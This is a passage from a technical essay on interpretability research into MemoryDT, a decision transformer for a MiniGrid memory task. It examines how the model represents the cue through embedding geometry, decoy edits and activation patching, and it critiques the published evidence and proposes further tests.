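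The published accounts disagree on two small details, neither of which affects the behaviour described here. Bloom first gave the context as 26 tokens, or nine timesteps. In the comments under *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bailey also gives nine, while Bloom gives ten. Both put the first observation in S5, which is consistent with either nine slots numbered from 1 or ten numbered from 0. Bloom also lists the learned return vector as 128 long, which does not match the residual stream's width of 256. The number may be left over from the one-layer model, since the example command in the project's documentation, *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, sets a width of 128.

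### A fixed routine with one choice

Bloom learned most of what he reports about MemoryDT's behaviour by playing the game in his app, where the player moves the agent from the keyboard and can overrule the model to see what it would do next. He considered this essential because episodes vary so little. He gives no counts for most of these observations.

Left alone, the model follows a set routine with high confidence at every step. It walks to the end of the corridor, turns towards a target and walks forward. At a requested return of about 0.9 it goes to the matching target, and at 0 it goes to the other one. There is one exception, in which it turns right three times. If the player always takes the most probable action, Bloom's descriptions imply these moves from the choice point onwards:

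| Cue | Left target / right target | Requested return about 0.9 | Requested return 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key / ball | Right, right, right, forward | Right, forward |
| Key | Ball / key | Right, forward | Left, forward |
| Ball | Key / ball | Right, forward | Left, forward |
| Ball | Ball / key | Left, forward | Right, forward |

As with the one-layer model, the requested return can steer MemoryDT towards success or failure but gives little finer control. Bloom found that MemoryDT had not learned how the return depends on the time taken.

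The requested return also changes how much probability the model puts on a single action. At 0, the probabilities are much more spread out, and some go to useless actions such as "done" and "drop". Bloom never saw this at 0.90. In his summary, he links the effect to a request of 0 combined with an agent that has left the routine. The difference makes sense given the recordings, because only one sequence of moves earns the highest return in each variant, while a great many earn 0.

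### The cached decision

The choice point is the only place on the routine where the model chooses between two paths. If the player turns the agent the other way there, the model still walks forward, except in the case with three right turns. Bloom calls this a cached decision. The model follows the turn already made instead of the cue, even when it had given the opposite turn a higher probability one step earlier.

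After a wrong turn, the agent faces a target two squares ahead, and the observation that shows the cue is still in the context. A model that compared the target with the cue could correct the mistake by turning the agent around.

The model probably had little practice at this in the recordings. In an episode with a return of 0.892 the agent wasted no moves, so the turn was always correct and a step forward always followed. An agent that turned the wrong way and then corrected itself needed at least eight steps, for a return of 1 − 0.9 × 8/50 = 0.856. No recording therefore exactly matches the situation a player creates by forcing a wrong turn while requesting 0.90. The model may well respond to 0.856 and 0.90 in the same way, since it handles timing poorly, but Bloom doesn't say how many corrected episodes the data contained.

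The network may not need to store its decision anywhere, although "cached" implies that it does, for instance in the token for the turn. After the turn, a target is directly ahead in the agent's view, and a habit of moving forward whenever that is the case would produce the same behaviour without using the action token. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by changing the last action token from "left" to "right" without changing the observations, but Bloom reports no such edit.

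### Looking back at the cue

The exception occurs when the cue is a key, the upper target is a key and the lower one a ball, and the requested return is about 0.9. The agent crosses the map from left to right, so the key is on its left and it should turn left. At the choice point, no action is clearly more probable than the others. If the player always takes the most probable action, the agent turns right twice, so it faces back down the corridor, then turns right a third time and walks to the key.

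The cue is visible again from the look-back position. It appears at (4,2) in the agent's window, one of the positions Bloom and Bailey list for it in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*. The two targets are also visible, one on each side, so a single observation now contains everything needed to choose between them. The detour adds two steps and lowers the return from 0.892 to 0.856.

At a requested return of 0, the model turns right, towards the losing ball, 88% of the time. Bloom takes this as a sign that the model has the information about which action loses, which would count against the idea that it has lost the cue in this layout and has to fetch it again. The percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because a right turn is also the first move of the look-back. The two behaviours differ in the next move, when the model walks on to the ball at 0 but turns again at 0.9.

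Two episodes in the table provide a better argument. Both are at 0.9, with the key on the left and the ball on the right, but the cue is a key in one and a ball in the other. The most probable first turn is right in both. After that turn, the episodes have the same current view and list of actions, and differ only in their first observation. Yet the model then walks forward if the cue was a ball and turns again if it was a key. Even here, information about the cue must still affect the model's predictions after the turn, so the cached decision is less complete than its name implies.

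The look-back may also explain an odd result in the later work. Bloom and Bailey found that reversing the model's internal signal for the cue often reversed its preference between left and right, but not for the layout "Key-Ball" at a requested return of 0.892. If that label means the key is on the left, we would expect this failure, because right is the more likely first turn for both cues. Bloom and Bailey don't make this connection, and they left the failure for future work.

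MemoryDT looks back in only one of the four variants, and the reason is unknown. The recurrent agent may have looked back in that layout, and MemoryDT may have copied it. Successful look-backs earn a positive return, so a model that learned them from the recordings would reproduce them when the requested return is 0.9 but not when it is 0. That would resolve the apparent contradiction. Bloom planned to compare the two agents' action preferences directly but had not yet done so.

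### Do earlier actions identify the demonstrator?

MemoryDT's input has no token for the agent's temperature, which was 1 in some episodes and 5 in others, but a good guess at it would improve the model's predictions. With the invented figures above, the best action has probability 0.96 at temperature 1 and 0.31 at temperature 5. A model that could not distinguish the two would predict the average over the recordings, about 0.53, which is wrong for both.

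Earlier actions are good evidence of which agent produced the episode. Before any action, the odds are 2 to 1 that it was the temperature-5 agent. Each best move is about 3.1 times as likely at temperature 1, so four in a row multiply the odds for the temperature-1 agent by about 90, to 45 to 1. A given useless action, such as "drop", is about 18 times as likely at temperature 5. A single drop after those four moves would cut the odds to about 2.5 to 1, and a second would reverse them to about 7 to 1 for the temperature-5 agent. A model that made this inference would be confident while the episode followed the routine and much less confident after a few odd moves.

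In support, Bloom noted that in layer 0, head 0, at a requested return of 0.90, action tokens attend to earlier actions as well as to S5. He suspected this was either a form of memorisation or a way of working out which agent the model was simulating. He also noticed that when a player pushes the agent off the best route, the model seems to start imitating the high-temperature agent.

The attention pattern is weak evidence. MemoryDT predicts its moves at observation tokens, which attend to S5 in this head. Information that the action tokens collect in layer 0 can affect the choice of move only if an observation token attends to them in a later layer, and Bloom reports no such step. Another weakness is that the pattern comes from a requested return of 0.90, where the demonstrator's identity should matter least, because either agent has to make the same moves to earn the highest return. At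 a requested return of 0, the action tokens after R7 attend to that return token instead.

The change in behaviour could also come from the agent's observations, which change along with its actions when it is pushed off its route. The temperature-5 agent presumably produced most of the recordings made in unusual positions, so the current view is a clue to which agent made the recording. A network that made no use of its past actions could still become less certain in those positions.

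### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

The general problem is well known in work on imitation, and *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results, but not given the prize's location, correctly learns that the chosen box always holds the prize. When the model then picks a box at random, it applies the same inference to its own choice and predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance is only one half.

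The error is in how the model updates on an action. Let θ be the location of the prize and a the chosen box. For an expert's action, Bayes' rule gives P(θ | a) proportional to P(a | θ) P(θ). For an action chosen without knowledge of θ, the model should drop the factor P(a | θ) and leave P(θ) unchanged. Ortega and colleagues call it a self-delusion when the model keeps the factor in this second case.

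MemoryDT's cached decision looks similar, since the model treats a turn forced by the player as if a competent agent had chosen it. But MemoryDT has the cue and the targets in its context, whereas the prize's location is hidden in the example from Ortega and colleagues. They show that treating an action as evidence does no harm when the model observes the deciding fact. Their argument therefore doesn't show that the cached decision is unavoidable, and it is still more likely to be a shortcut learned from recordings with few corrected turns.

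The demonstrator's temperature, however, is hidden. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) study this version of the problem in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. A model trained on many agents treats an action as evidence about who is acting, and so about what that agent will do next. In their example, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Choosing diamonds every time always wins, choosing a heart first wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among random players, a first diamond leads to a win only a quarter of the time, so two thirds of winners began with a heart. A model trained on these players and asked for a win will therefore usually start with a heart, even though it would always choose the two remaining diamonds if it started with a diamond. Douglas and colleagues showed both kinds of failure in decision transformers trained on simple games,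 and found that retraining the models on their own actions reduced them.

Recorded behaviour can also reveal a demonstrator's skill in MiniGrid. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that estimates each demonstrator's expertise without labels while learning a policy. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings across robotics, MiniGrid and chess. But the method is designed to estimate expertise explicitly, so these results do not show that an ordinary decision transformer forms such an estimate.

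This work makes Bloom's hypothesis plausible, because the information is available and an accurate predictor would benefit from using it. But it gives no reason to think that layer 0, head 0 is the part of MemoryDT that uses it.

### A patch on the action tokens

Bloom reported no causal test of the hypothesis. His published patching experiments changed the cue or the requested return and left the actions alone.

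A suitable test would use two runs with the same cue, layout, requested return and number of steps, both ending at the choice point. One run would follow the routine after a few harmless delays, and the other would contain several useless actions. The requested return should be 0, where the model's uncertainty varies most. The experimenter would copy the activations at the action tokens from the erratic run into the steadier one, leaving the return and observation tokens unchanged. If the model's action probabilities at S9 then spread out, the action tokens carry information that makes it less certain. The reverse patch should make the probabilities more concentrated. The usual left-minus-right logit difference could miss this effect, so it would be better to measure the entropy of the action probabilities and the total probability of useless actions.

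In later layers, the activations at an action token also contain information from observations. Patching only the initial action embeddings would avoid this, but the actions and views in the patched history may not match. Patching only the output of layer 0, head 0 at those positions would then test the head that Bloom singled out.

A positive result would not show whether the model infers a demonstrator or has only memorised which actions tend to follow which. Training a second model with the temperature supplied as an extra token would help distinguish these explanations. If earlier actions matter because they reveal the temperature, patching them should have much less effect in the second model.

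Bloom had also trained models without a return token, but he had not yet adapted his app to analyse them. They would have been a useful comparison because they have one fewer clue about the demonstrator. In a progress report on the funding site Manifund, he wrote that attempts to find circuits in the gridworld models had produced several negative results, partly because the processing was spread across many components. He added that he had since moved to language models.

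## In what form does MemoryDT hold the cue?

Those negative results came from attempts to trace whole circuits. In October 2023, Bloom and Bailey reported more progress on the narrower question of how the vectors entering the network at S5 represent the cue before any attention head reads them. In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, they edited the first observation, measured the left-or-right preference at the choice point, and treated the circuits in between as a black box.

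### From a view to a vector

In symbols, the observation token at timestep t is a sum of learned vectors:

O(t) = Σ I(t, i, j, c) × f(i, j, c)

The sum runs over columns i, rows j and channels c. The vector f(i, j, c) has 256 entries, and I(t, i, j, c) is 1 if the item is present at timestep t and 0 otherwise. At the start of a key episode, for example, I is 1 for "key at (2,6)" and 0 for "ball at (2,6)". Of the 980 possible items, about 147 are present in any one view, because each of the 49 squares has an object, a colour and a state.

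Replacing a key cue with a ball changes only one term:

O(ball cue) − O(key cue) = f(2, 6, ball) − f(2, 6, key)

This difference is the same whatever else is in view, so the encoding guarantees that some direction separates the two cues when seen from the starting position. It doesn't guarantee that the same direction separates them from other viewpoints, because f(4, 2, key), the vector for the same key when the agent looks back at it, began training as a random vector unrelated to f(2, 6, key). The question is whether training gave these vectors a common part that means "the cue is a key".

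### Searching the learned vectors

Bloom and Bailey first looked at the lengths of the vectors, which all started at about 0.32. Some grew during training, and the longest included those for keys, balls and the colour green. "Ball at (2,6)" was also among the longest, as expected for a cue, but so was "ball at (0,6)", which should appear only if the agent has moved the ball. Many other vectors stayed short because training hardly updated them.

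Bloom and Bailey next compared the vectors' directions by computing the cosine similarity of every pair of key and ball vectors, then used a clustering algorithm to place similar vectors next to each other. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for exact opposites. Two random vectors with 256 entries typically have a similarity within about 0.06 of zero, so large positive or negative values are unlikely to arise by chance.

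The vectors for a key and a ball at the same square tended to point in opposite directions. A key and a ball can never occupy the same square at once, and Bloom and Bailey note that small artificial networks also represent mutually exclusive features as opposites. The vectors for items that occur together tended to point the same way. For example, "key at (1,2)" resembled "ball at (5,2)", because these are the two targets of one layout as seen from the start.

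Bloom and Bailey suspected that training updates push and pull the vectors into these arrangements, but knew of no precise account. For items that occur together, the formula for the token supplies one. If L is the training loss, then

∂L/∂f(i, j, c) = Σ I(t, i, j, c) × ∂L/∂O(t)

where the sum runs over timesteps. Two items that are always present together receive identical updates, so their vectors can differ only by their random starting values. As the vectors grow, that difference matters less and the directions converge.

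The most informative cluster contained keys at (0,5), (2,6) and (4,2), all squares where the cue can appear in the agent's view. The cue is at (2,6) at the start, at (1,5) or (0,5) if the agent turns left early in the corridor, and at (4,2) or (4,3) if it looks back. The cue occupies only one of these squares in any single view, so the vectors cannot have become similar by occurring together. More likely, training pushed them in the same direction because the later layers use them all for the same purpose. Bloom and Bailey call this semantic similarity.

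### One direction for the cue, two for the targets

Bloom and Bailey used principal component analysis (PCA) to extract the common part. PCA subtracts the average from a set of vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. PCA had not been informative when applied to the whole set of embeddings, so they applied it to the cue vectors alone.

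The first component explained about 60% of the variance, and the first two together explained 85.12%. Six vectors of equal length in unrelated directions would spread their variance over five components, at 20% each. Three unrelated pairs of exact opposites would spread it over three components, at a third each. The cue vectors therefore have more in common than the opposition between keys and balls at each square. Bloom and Bailey report the 60% figure for six vectors, but they name four positions, which would give eight vectors. Six would fit keys and balls at (0,5), (2,6) and (4,2), the three positions they used in the later tests.

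The first component separates keys from balls whatever their position, and Bloom and Bailey call this direction the instruction feature. They also compared it with the vectors for keys and balls at every other square. The feature was present to varying degrees at many squares where the agent might see the cue, usually with similar size but opposite signs for a key and a ball.

The second component is harder to interpret. It distinguishes between the cue seen from the start and the cue seen on looking back, but its sign reverses between keys and balls. Some reversal is expected if the ball vector at each square is roughly the negative of the key vector, since every coordinate then has the opposite sign. The component cannot represent the viewpoint alone, because it would then have the same sign for both objects. It may reflect only that the pairs of opposite vectors don't lie along exactly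 the same line.

Two further details count against reading the component as a viewpoint feature. Keys and balls at (4,3), another place where the agent sees the cue when looking back, have almost none of it, while keys and balls at (3,4) have a noticeable amount. The square at (3,4) is two squares straight ahead of the agent, where a target stands after the turn at the choice point. The component may therefore include some information about targets, though this is an inference from the layout of the window.

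PCA could also have missed a real second feature, because its components must be at right angles and a network's features need not be. If MemoryDT used two cue features at an angle of 60 degrees, no pair of principal components could match both. Bloom and Bailey suspected this constraint was why they found no interpretable second direction. For the same reason, the first component may only approximate the direction that the later layers read.

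The target vectors have a different geometry:

| | Cue vectors | Target vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by two components | 85.12% | 83.69% |
| First component | Key or ball, from any viewpoint | Layout seen from the start |
| Second component | Unclear | Layout seen from the end of the corridor |
| Causal test | Decoys and direct edits | None |

The description of the second target component gives the starting positions, (1,2) and (5,2), which appears to be a mistake for (1,6) and (5,6). Each viewpoint has its own direction for "key on the left, ball on the right", and the two directions are nearly perpendicular. The starting direction also appears faintly at (1,3) and (1,4), where the left target is after the agent takes one or two steps forward.

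MemoryDT has one shared direction for the cue but largely separate directions for the layout, possibly because the agent sees the layout again at the choice point, so matching it to the view from the start would be of little use. Bloom and Bailey saw weak evidence of a general target feature and thought that longer training might have strengthened it. They didn't test whether either target direction affects the action.

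They describe the overlap among all these vectors as superposition, in which a network represents several features along shared dimensions. Superposition is isotropic when features spread as far apart as they can, as the two target directions roughly do, and anisotropic when related features bunch together, as the cue vectors do. Lack of room, a common explanation for superposition, probably does not account for the cue cluster. The 256 dimensions are too few for all 980 vectors to be at right angles to one another, but they are enough for the 98 key and ball vectors. In his update on Manifund, Bloom wrote that the network had extensive superposition despite plenty of capacity, and that flawed intuitions about superposition and capacity had complicated the earlier search for circuits.

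### Decoys in the first frame

If the vectors share a cue direction, extra objects should be able to cancel the real cue. Suppose a key at (2,6) adds 1 to the token's instruction feature and each ball at another cue position subtracts about 1. One ball would then bring the total to about 0, and two would bring it to about −1, the value for a real ball cue, even though the key is still there.

Bloom and Bailey tested this prediction with five versions of the first frame. One was unchanged and one had the real cue swapped. The other three kept the real cue and added the opposite object at (0,5), at (4,2) or at both. (Their list of edits gives (4,2) as (2,4), but the results use (4,2).) They added the object's vector but not one for its colour. After the first frame, the agent walked forward four times and then had to choose a turn. They used four variants of the task, each with requested returns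 of 0 and 0.892, for a total of eight cases.

Each edit's score was the restored logit difference, scaled so that 0 matches the original frame and 1 matches a real swap of the cue. With both decoys, most scores were between about 0.80 and 0.90, and the best was 0.92. No first frame in training contained such a combination of objects, so the prediction was demanding, and the result is good evidence that the positions share a direction that the network uses.

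The agent may still turn the original way even when the score is high. Suppose the logit difference is originally 4. If a real swap brings it to −4, a score of 0.85 puts it at −2.8, clearly in favour of right. If a real swap only brings it to −0.5, the same score leaves it at about 0.2, still slightly in favour of left.

In about half the cases, one decoy alone had roughly half the effect of both together, as expected if their effects simply add. In some others, it had almost no effect. The effect also depended on the decoy's position. With a ball as the cue, the layout "Ball-Key" and a requested return of 0, a key at (0,5) alone had 0.43 of the effect of the pair, but a key at (4,2) alone had only 0.03.

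These results may reflect how the later layers respond to a single feature, even though they look like evidence against one. In the invented example below, the cue is a ball, with a feature value of −1. A key decoy at (0,5) adds 1 to this value, and one at (4,2) adds 0.8. The last three columns give the effect scores under three possible responses. The S-curves are logistic functions, 1 / (1 + exp(−5(x − m))), where x is the feature value and m is the centre, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

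| First frame | Feature value | Straight line | S-curve centred on 0 | S-curve centred on 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball cue only | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key decoy at (0,5) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Key decoy at (4,2) | −0.2 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Both decoys | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Key cue only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the last curve, each decoy has almost no effect alone, but the two together reach 0.88. Getting 0.43 from one decoy and 0.03 from the other would require a steeper curve or decoys that differ more in strength.

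The decoys add the same vectors whatever the layout or requested return, so for a given cue, any difference in their scores between cases must come from what the network does with the token afterwards. Bloom and Bailey found responses of different shapes. The response to a ball cue with the layout "Ball-Key" and a requested return of 0.892 looked almost sigmoidal (S-shaped), while the response to a key cue with "Key-Ball" and a requested return of 0 might have been a straight line. They took this as a hint that the network may use different mechanisms in different cases.

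A single-feature explanation can still be tested. If every response rises or falls steadily with the feature, then for a given cue the same decoy must be stronger in all four combinations of layout and return. If the order reverses in any of them, something besides the feature matters.

### Editing the feature directly

A decoy changes the token in many directions. Across the cue group, 40% of the variance lies outside the first component. In a vector with that split, the part outside the feature is about 0.8 times as long as the part along it (the square root of 0.4/0.6). This outside part could also have affected the turn.

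Bloom and Bailey made two checks. They first measured how much of the instruction feature each edited token contained. The two decoys together did not shift it as far as a real swap of the cue, which may explain why their scores fell short of 1. They then changed the feature directly, without adding any objects. If v is a vector of length 1 along the feature, an edit of this kind can set the token's feature value to any chosen number a:

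O′ = O + (a − v · O) v

The part of the token orthogonal to v stays the same. When Bloom and Bailey plotted the logit difference against the feature value, the curves resembled those from the decoy experiment but were clearer. They concluded that the feature "entirely explains" the decoy results.

The direct edits are strong evidence that changing this one direction is enough to change the model's preference. They also make it unlikely that the decoys work merely by disturbing the network. A general disturbance might push the model towards left or right, but it would not favour opposite turns in the two layouts, as a change of cue does.

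The evidence doesn't support the word "entirely". The direct edits show that the feature can produce the effect, but the rest of each decoy's vector may also contribute. The two experiments also aren't fully independent. PCA derived v from the same vectors that served as cue and decoys, so moving along v and adding the decoys change the token in similar ways, and some resemblance between the curves was to be expected.

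A more direct test would keep both decoys in the frame and set the feature back to its original value. If the original preference returned in full, the decoys would be acting only through the feature. The converse test would remove the part along v from each decoy's vector and add only the remainder, which should have no effect if the decoys act only through the feature. Another control would place a decoy at a square whose vector contains little of the feature. Bloom and Bailey reported none of these tests. Their results support the claim that the decoys act mainly through the instruction feature.

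### Where the exclusive-or fails

In the same experiments, reversing the sign of the cue feature did not reverse MemoryDT's preferred turn for every layout and requested return, as it would if the model followed the exclusive-or rule.

In MemoryDT it often did, but not for the "Key-Ball" layout at 0.892. The model mostly follows the rule at a high requested return and the opposite rule at a low one, but Bloom and Bailey concluded that it does not quite implement the exclusive-or.

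The exception is probably the layout that triggers the look-back. At a high requested return, it is the only layout in which the agent first turns right regardless of the cue.

Two numbers in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* support this inference. In the look-back layout, Bloom measured a left-minus-right logit difference of −0.066 with a key cue, which means nearly even odds between the turns, and −8.275 with a ball cue, which means odds of about 3,900 to 1 in favour of right. He labelled both as results for a request of 0, but they fit a request of 0.9 better. For a request of 0 with a key cue, he reported an 88% preference for right, which is incompatible with nearly even odds. He also described the strong preference for right after a ball cue as a failure, although the ball is on the right in this layout, so turning right would succeed.

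If the numbers do belong to 0.9, the cue has a large effect even in the exceptional case. Changing it from a ball to a key raises the logit difference by more than 8, in the direction the rule requires, but both values still favour turning right. A working exclusive-or plus a constant bias of about 4 towards turning right would produce this pattern. The model would then be using the cue correctly while something else, perhaps the look-back habit, shifts the first turn.

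On this reading, MemoryDT's failure to compute the exclusive-or affects only which way the agent turns first, because looking back still brings it to the matching target.

### A second model with the same weakness

Bloom and Bailey repeated the decoy test on MemoryDT-GatedMLP, a variant trained on the same recordings. A gated MLP multiplies two transformed copies of its input, so that one can control how much of the other passes through. The decoys also worked on this model. As a pair, their effect was closer to that of a real swap than in MemoryDT, and sometimes larger.

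The uneven results also recurred. With a ball cue, the layout "Ball-Key" and a request of 0, a key at (0,5) again had more effect than a key at (4,2). If the two models started from different random weights, chance is unlikely to have produced the same imbalance twice. The imbalance more likely comes from the recordings or the task, for example how often the agent saw the cue from each viewpoint.

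The transfer is only modest evidence of generality, because the two models are similar and learned from the same episodes. Bloom and Bailey did not find the result surprising. The decoys show that both models combine the cue positions in a similar way, but comparing the geometry would require a separate PCA of the second model's embeddings. A stronger test would use a model trained on recordings from a different agent.

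Both models might be open to this trick because the cue appears in at most one place at a time in ordinary recordings, so a network that adds up the evidence from every cue position makes no mistakes during training. To resist the decoys, it would need an additional rule, such as counting only evidence from (2,6) in the first frame. Bloom and Bailey use this point against the claim that more interpretable networks are also more robust, since MemoryDT's way of detecting the cue is easy to describe and an experimenter can exploit it for that very reason. They considered this weak support for a more complicated relationship between interpretability and robustness, because one small model can't provide stronger evidence.

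### Beyond the standard route

All the decoy and direct-edit experiments used episodes in which the agent walks forward four times and then chooses a turn. The instruction feature is present at (0,5) and (4,2) because the agent sometimes sees the cue there after turning, but the experiments put objects at those positions only in the first frame. It is unknown whether MemoryDT uses the feature the same way when the agent actually turns early or looks back. Bloom and Bailey planned to study other trajectories.

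An episode with an early left turn would allow a more natural test, because the cue would appear in two observations, one at (2,6) and the other at (1,5) or (0,5). An experimenter could reverse the feature in only one of them and see which observation the turn follows. If their effects add up, reversing one should weaken the preference without reversing it. If the network relies on one observation, for example the first or the most recent, only reversing that one should affect the preference.

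The experiments also don't show whether the network carries the cue itself to the choice point or only a turn already chosen at S5, because reversing the feature at S5 would change the turn either way. An experimenter could test this by leaving S5 unchanged and swapping the targets only in the later observations. The turn would then reverse only if the network carried the cue.

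## Which heads and layers bring the cue and the requested return to the choice point?

Finding out whether MemoryDT carries the cue itself or a turn it has already computed requires looking at what happens between S5 and S9. Most of the published evidence is in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, where Bloom showed one head's attention pattern and reported two patching experiments. He presented the experiments as curiosities, and both used the layout in which the model looks back. They suggest that the cue leaves S5 early and that the requested return acts mainly through the middle layer's MLP, but they do not establish which heads move the cue or the requested return.

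### What one head attends to

Bloom numbers layers and heads from 0, so MemoryDT's layers are 0, 1 and 2. He showed the attention pattern of layer 0, head 0 at two requested returns.

| Attending token | Request of 0.90 | Request of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | S5 | S5 |
| Action | S5 and earlier actions | R7, for actions after it |
| Return | Not described | R7, for returns after it |

This head is a good candidate for bringing the cue to the choice point, since S9 is an observation token. But layer 0 has seven other heads, and the pattern alone is weak evidence.

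The same head probably does not bring the requested return to S9. Its observation tokens do not attend to the return tokens when the requested return is 0.90, and they still attend to S5 when it is 0. The return probably reaches S9 through other heads, or in two stages, where one head copies it to an action or return token and a later head copies it from there to S9.

In layer 0, no information has yet moved between tokens, so an action token's query is the same for either requested return, as are the keys of the observation and action tokens. Only the keys of the return tokens can change the action token's attention and cause the switch to R7.

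LayerNorm may explain why those keys change so much. As in the one-layer model, a return token is the requested return times a learned vector, plus a vector for the timestep. At 0.90, the learned vector may dominate and make all the return tokens look similar. At 0, only the timestep vector and any fixed bias remain. If MemoryDT applies LayerNorm before attention, as most current transformers do, it would scale up what remains. The return tokens would then differ mostly by timestep, which would let a head pick out one of them. This is an inference from the architecture, and it doesn't explain why the head picks R7, the return token of the third real step. Bloom had theories about the change and promised to share them in his next post, but that post covered the cue instead.

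### Which request belongs to which run

Both patching experiments start from an episode where the cue is a key, the key is on the left and the ball is on the right. Bloom then changed either the cue or the requested return. The requested returns he gives for these runs conflict with his description of the model's behaviour and appear to be swapped.

| Cue | Left minus right | Request as labelled | Request that fits the behaviour |
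|---|---|---|---|
| Key | −0.066 | 0 | About 0.9 |
| Ball | −8.275 | 0 | About 0.9 |
| Key | −5.096 | 0.90 | 0 |

The first two rows are the cue results whose labels already looked wrong. The nearly even odds in the first row contradict the 88% preference for turning right at a requested return of 0. Turning right after a ball cue earns the reward.

The third row fits a request of 0. A difference of −5.096 makes right about 163 times as probable as left. If right has a probability of 0.88, left has about 0.005, which leaves roughly 0.11 for the other five actions. Bloom reports some probability on useless actions at a request of 0 but never at a request of 0.90.

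A swap also fits the failed reversal in the "Key-Ball" layout, which Bloom and Bailey reported only at 0.892.

A swapped label is a simpler explanation, though the runs may have come from a different version of the model or a different layout. Bloom also said he had rushed this part of the post and apologised in advance for anything unclear. With the labels corrected, the cue experiment compares a key with a ball at a requested return of about 0.9, and the return experiment compares requested returns of about 0.9 and 0.

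### Swapping the cue

In the first experiment, Bloom edited S5 to show a ball instead of a key, and the logit difference fell from −0.066 to −8.275. He then patched activations between the original and edited runs to trace the difference, and reported that the information moved "immediately" from S5 to S9.

Bloom's result suggests that the cue reaches the choice point directly rather than through the token for an early "forward". The action tokens also attend to S5 in layer 0, head 0, so they may hold copies of the cue too. These copies could serve as a backup if an experimenter blocked the direct route, but Bloom didn't report testing this.

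He also gave no restored fractions for this experiment and did not name the head. The result fits the attention pattern of layer 0, head 0, but would fit equally well if another head in layer 0 did the copying. Patching the output of each of the eight heads at S9 separately could show which head does the copying.

The look-back layout creates another difficulty, because the clean run has no real preference between left and right. If a patch only removed the corrupt run's preference for right, bringing the logit difference to 0, the restored logit difference would be (0 + 8.275) / (−0.066 + 8.275) = 1.01, as high as if the patch had restored the clean run perfectly. In an ordinary layout, where the clean run might be at +8 and the corrupt run at −8, the same patch would score only 0.5. Patching in this episode can therefore show where the signal for "right" passes when the cue is a ball, but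 it can't show that a key cue sends an equally strong signal for "left" along the same route.

### Changing the requested return

In the second experiment, Bloom changed all nine return tokens together. This keeps the input realistic but cannot show which ones the network uses. He thought the repeated token was bad for analysis and gave it as one reason he was considering a move to other kinds of trajectory model.

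Changing the request moved the logit difference from −0.066 to −5.096. Bloom described a kind of "collection" across components that led up to the layer-1 MLP, whose output restored 0.87 of the difference. In logits, that is

−5.096 + 0.87 × (−0.066 + 5.096) = −0.72

With this one patch, the odds for right over left fell from about 163 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

The layer-1 MLP is therefore the best-supported part of the return's route, though the evidence comes from one episode. The baseline problem applies here too, since a patch that only removed the preference for right would again score about 1.01. Bloom also doesn't say at which token the effect occurs. If the MLP acts at S9, heads in layers 0 and 1 must have brought the return there. If it acts at another token, a head in layer 2 must carry the result to S9.

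Bloom was puzzled that the output of the layer-2 MLP restored nothing, and wondered whether he had made a mistake. This MLP is the last component before the readout, so one might expect its output to contain what earlier layers had computed. If he had replaced the entire residual stream after layer 2, the score should have been 1, and a score of 0 would suggest an error.

But he refers to the MLP's output, which is only one of the vectors added to the residual stream, and a single component can score 0. The layer-1 MLP could add a vector that favors one turn directly to the stream, and the readout could use it without the layer-2 MLP. Copying the layer-2 MLP's output from one run to the other would then change nothing, provided that output contributed the same amount to left minus right at both requests.

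The layer-2 MLP might also respond to the request in a way that this measure doesn't detect. At a request of 0, the model puts more probability on useless actions such as "drop" and "done". If the MLP raised the logits of these actions without changing the gap between left and right, it would change the model's behaviour but still score 0. Measuring the total probability of the useless actions in the same patched runs would test this.

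The three logit differences also show that the effects of the cue and the requested return can't be additive. Bloom gave no figure for a ball cue with a requested return of 0, but the model turns left in that case, towards the losing key, so the difference must be positive.

| Cue | Request about 0.9 | Request 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Key | −0.066 | −5.096 |
| Ball | −8.275 | Above 0 |

Changing the cue alone lowers the difference by 8.21, and changing the request alone lowers it by 5.03. If these effects added, changing both would give −0.07 − 8.21 − 5.03 = −13.3. Changing both actually gives a value above 0, so a nonlinear step must raise the difference by more than 13 units.

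The layer-1 MLP could be where the model combines the cue with the requested return, but Bloom patched the return only with a key cue. If the MLP does combine them, patching its output from the high-request run into the low-request run should push the model towards turning left with a key cue, as it did in Bloom's test, and towards turning right with a ball cue.

In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey mention unpublished results suggesting that the model detects discrete ranges of requested return. The return token varies smoothly with the request, so sorting requests into ranges would also take a nonlinear step. They do not say where in the network this step occurs.

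### Neurons aligned with the actions

Neither post on MemoryDT reports direct logit attribution by head, although this method was central to the study of the one-layer model. Attribution on the two runs of the return experiment would have shown whether the layer-1 MLP's effect on the choice comes from writing directly to the output.

Bloom did publish a related measurement for the neurons in the MLPs. He used congruence, a measure that Joseph Miller and Clement Neo had introduced in work on the language model GPT-2. Each neuron adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation h. If u(a) is the readout vector for action a, the neuron adds

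h × (w · u(a))

to the logit for that action, ignoring LayerNorm. Congruence is the part in brackets, or how much the neuron would add for each unit of activation.

For left, right and forward, Bloom found more neurons with high congruence in each successive layer, and the congruence values also grew. This makes sense, because later layers have fewer steps left to convert information into an action. It also makes it more surprising that the layer-2 MLP contributed nothing when the return changed, since that layer had the most neurons aligned with the turns.

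The two findings are compatible because congruence depends only on the weights. A neuron can be strongly aligned with "left" and stay inactive at the choice point, or have the same activation for both requested returns. Some of these neurons may also act at other steps in the episode, such as the step forward after the turn. To connect congruence with the patching results, an experimenter would have to record each neuron's activation at S9 in both runs.

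### Carrying the cue or carrying the turn

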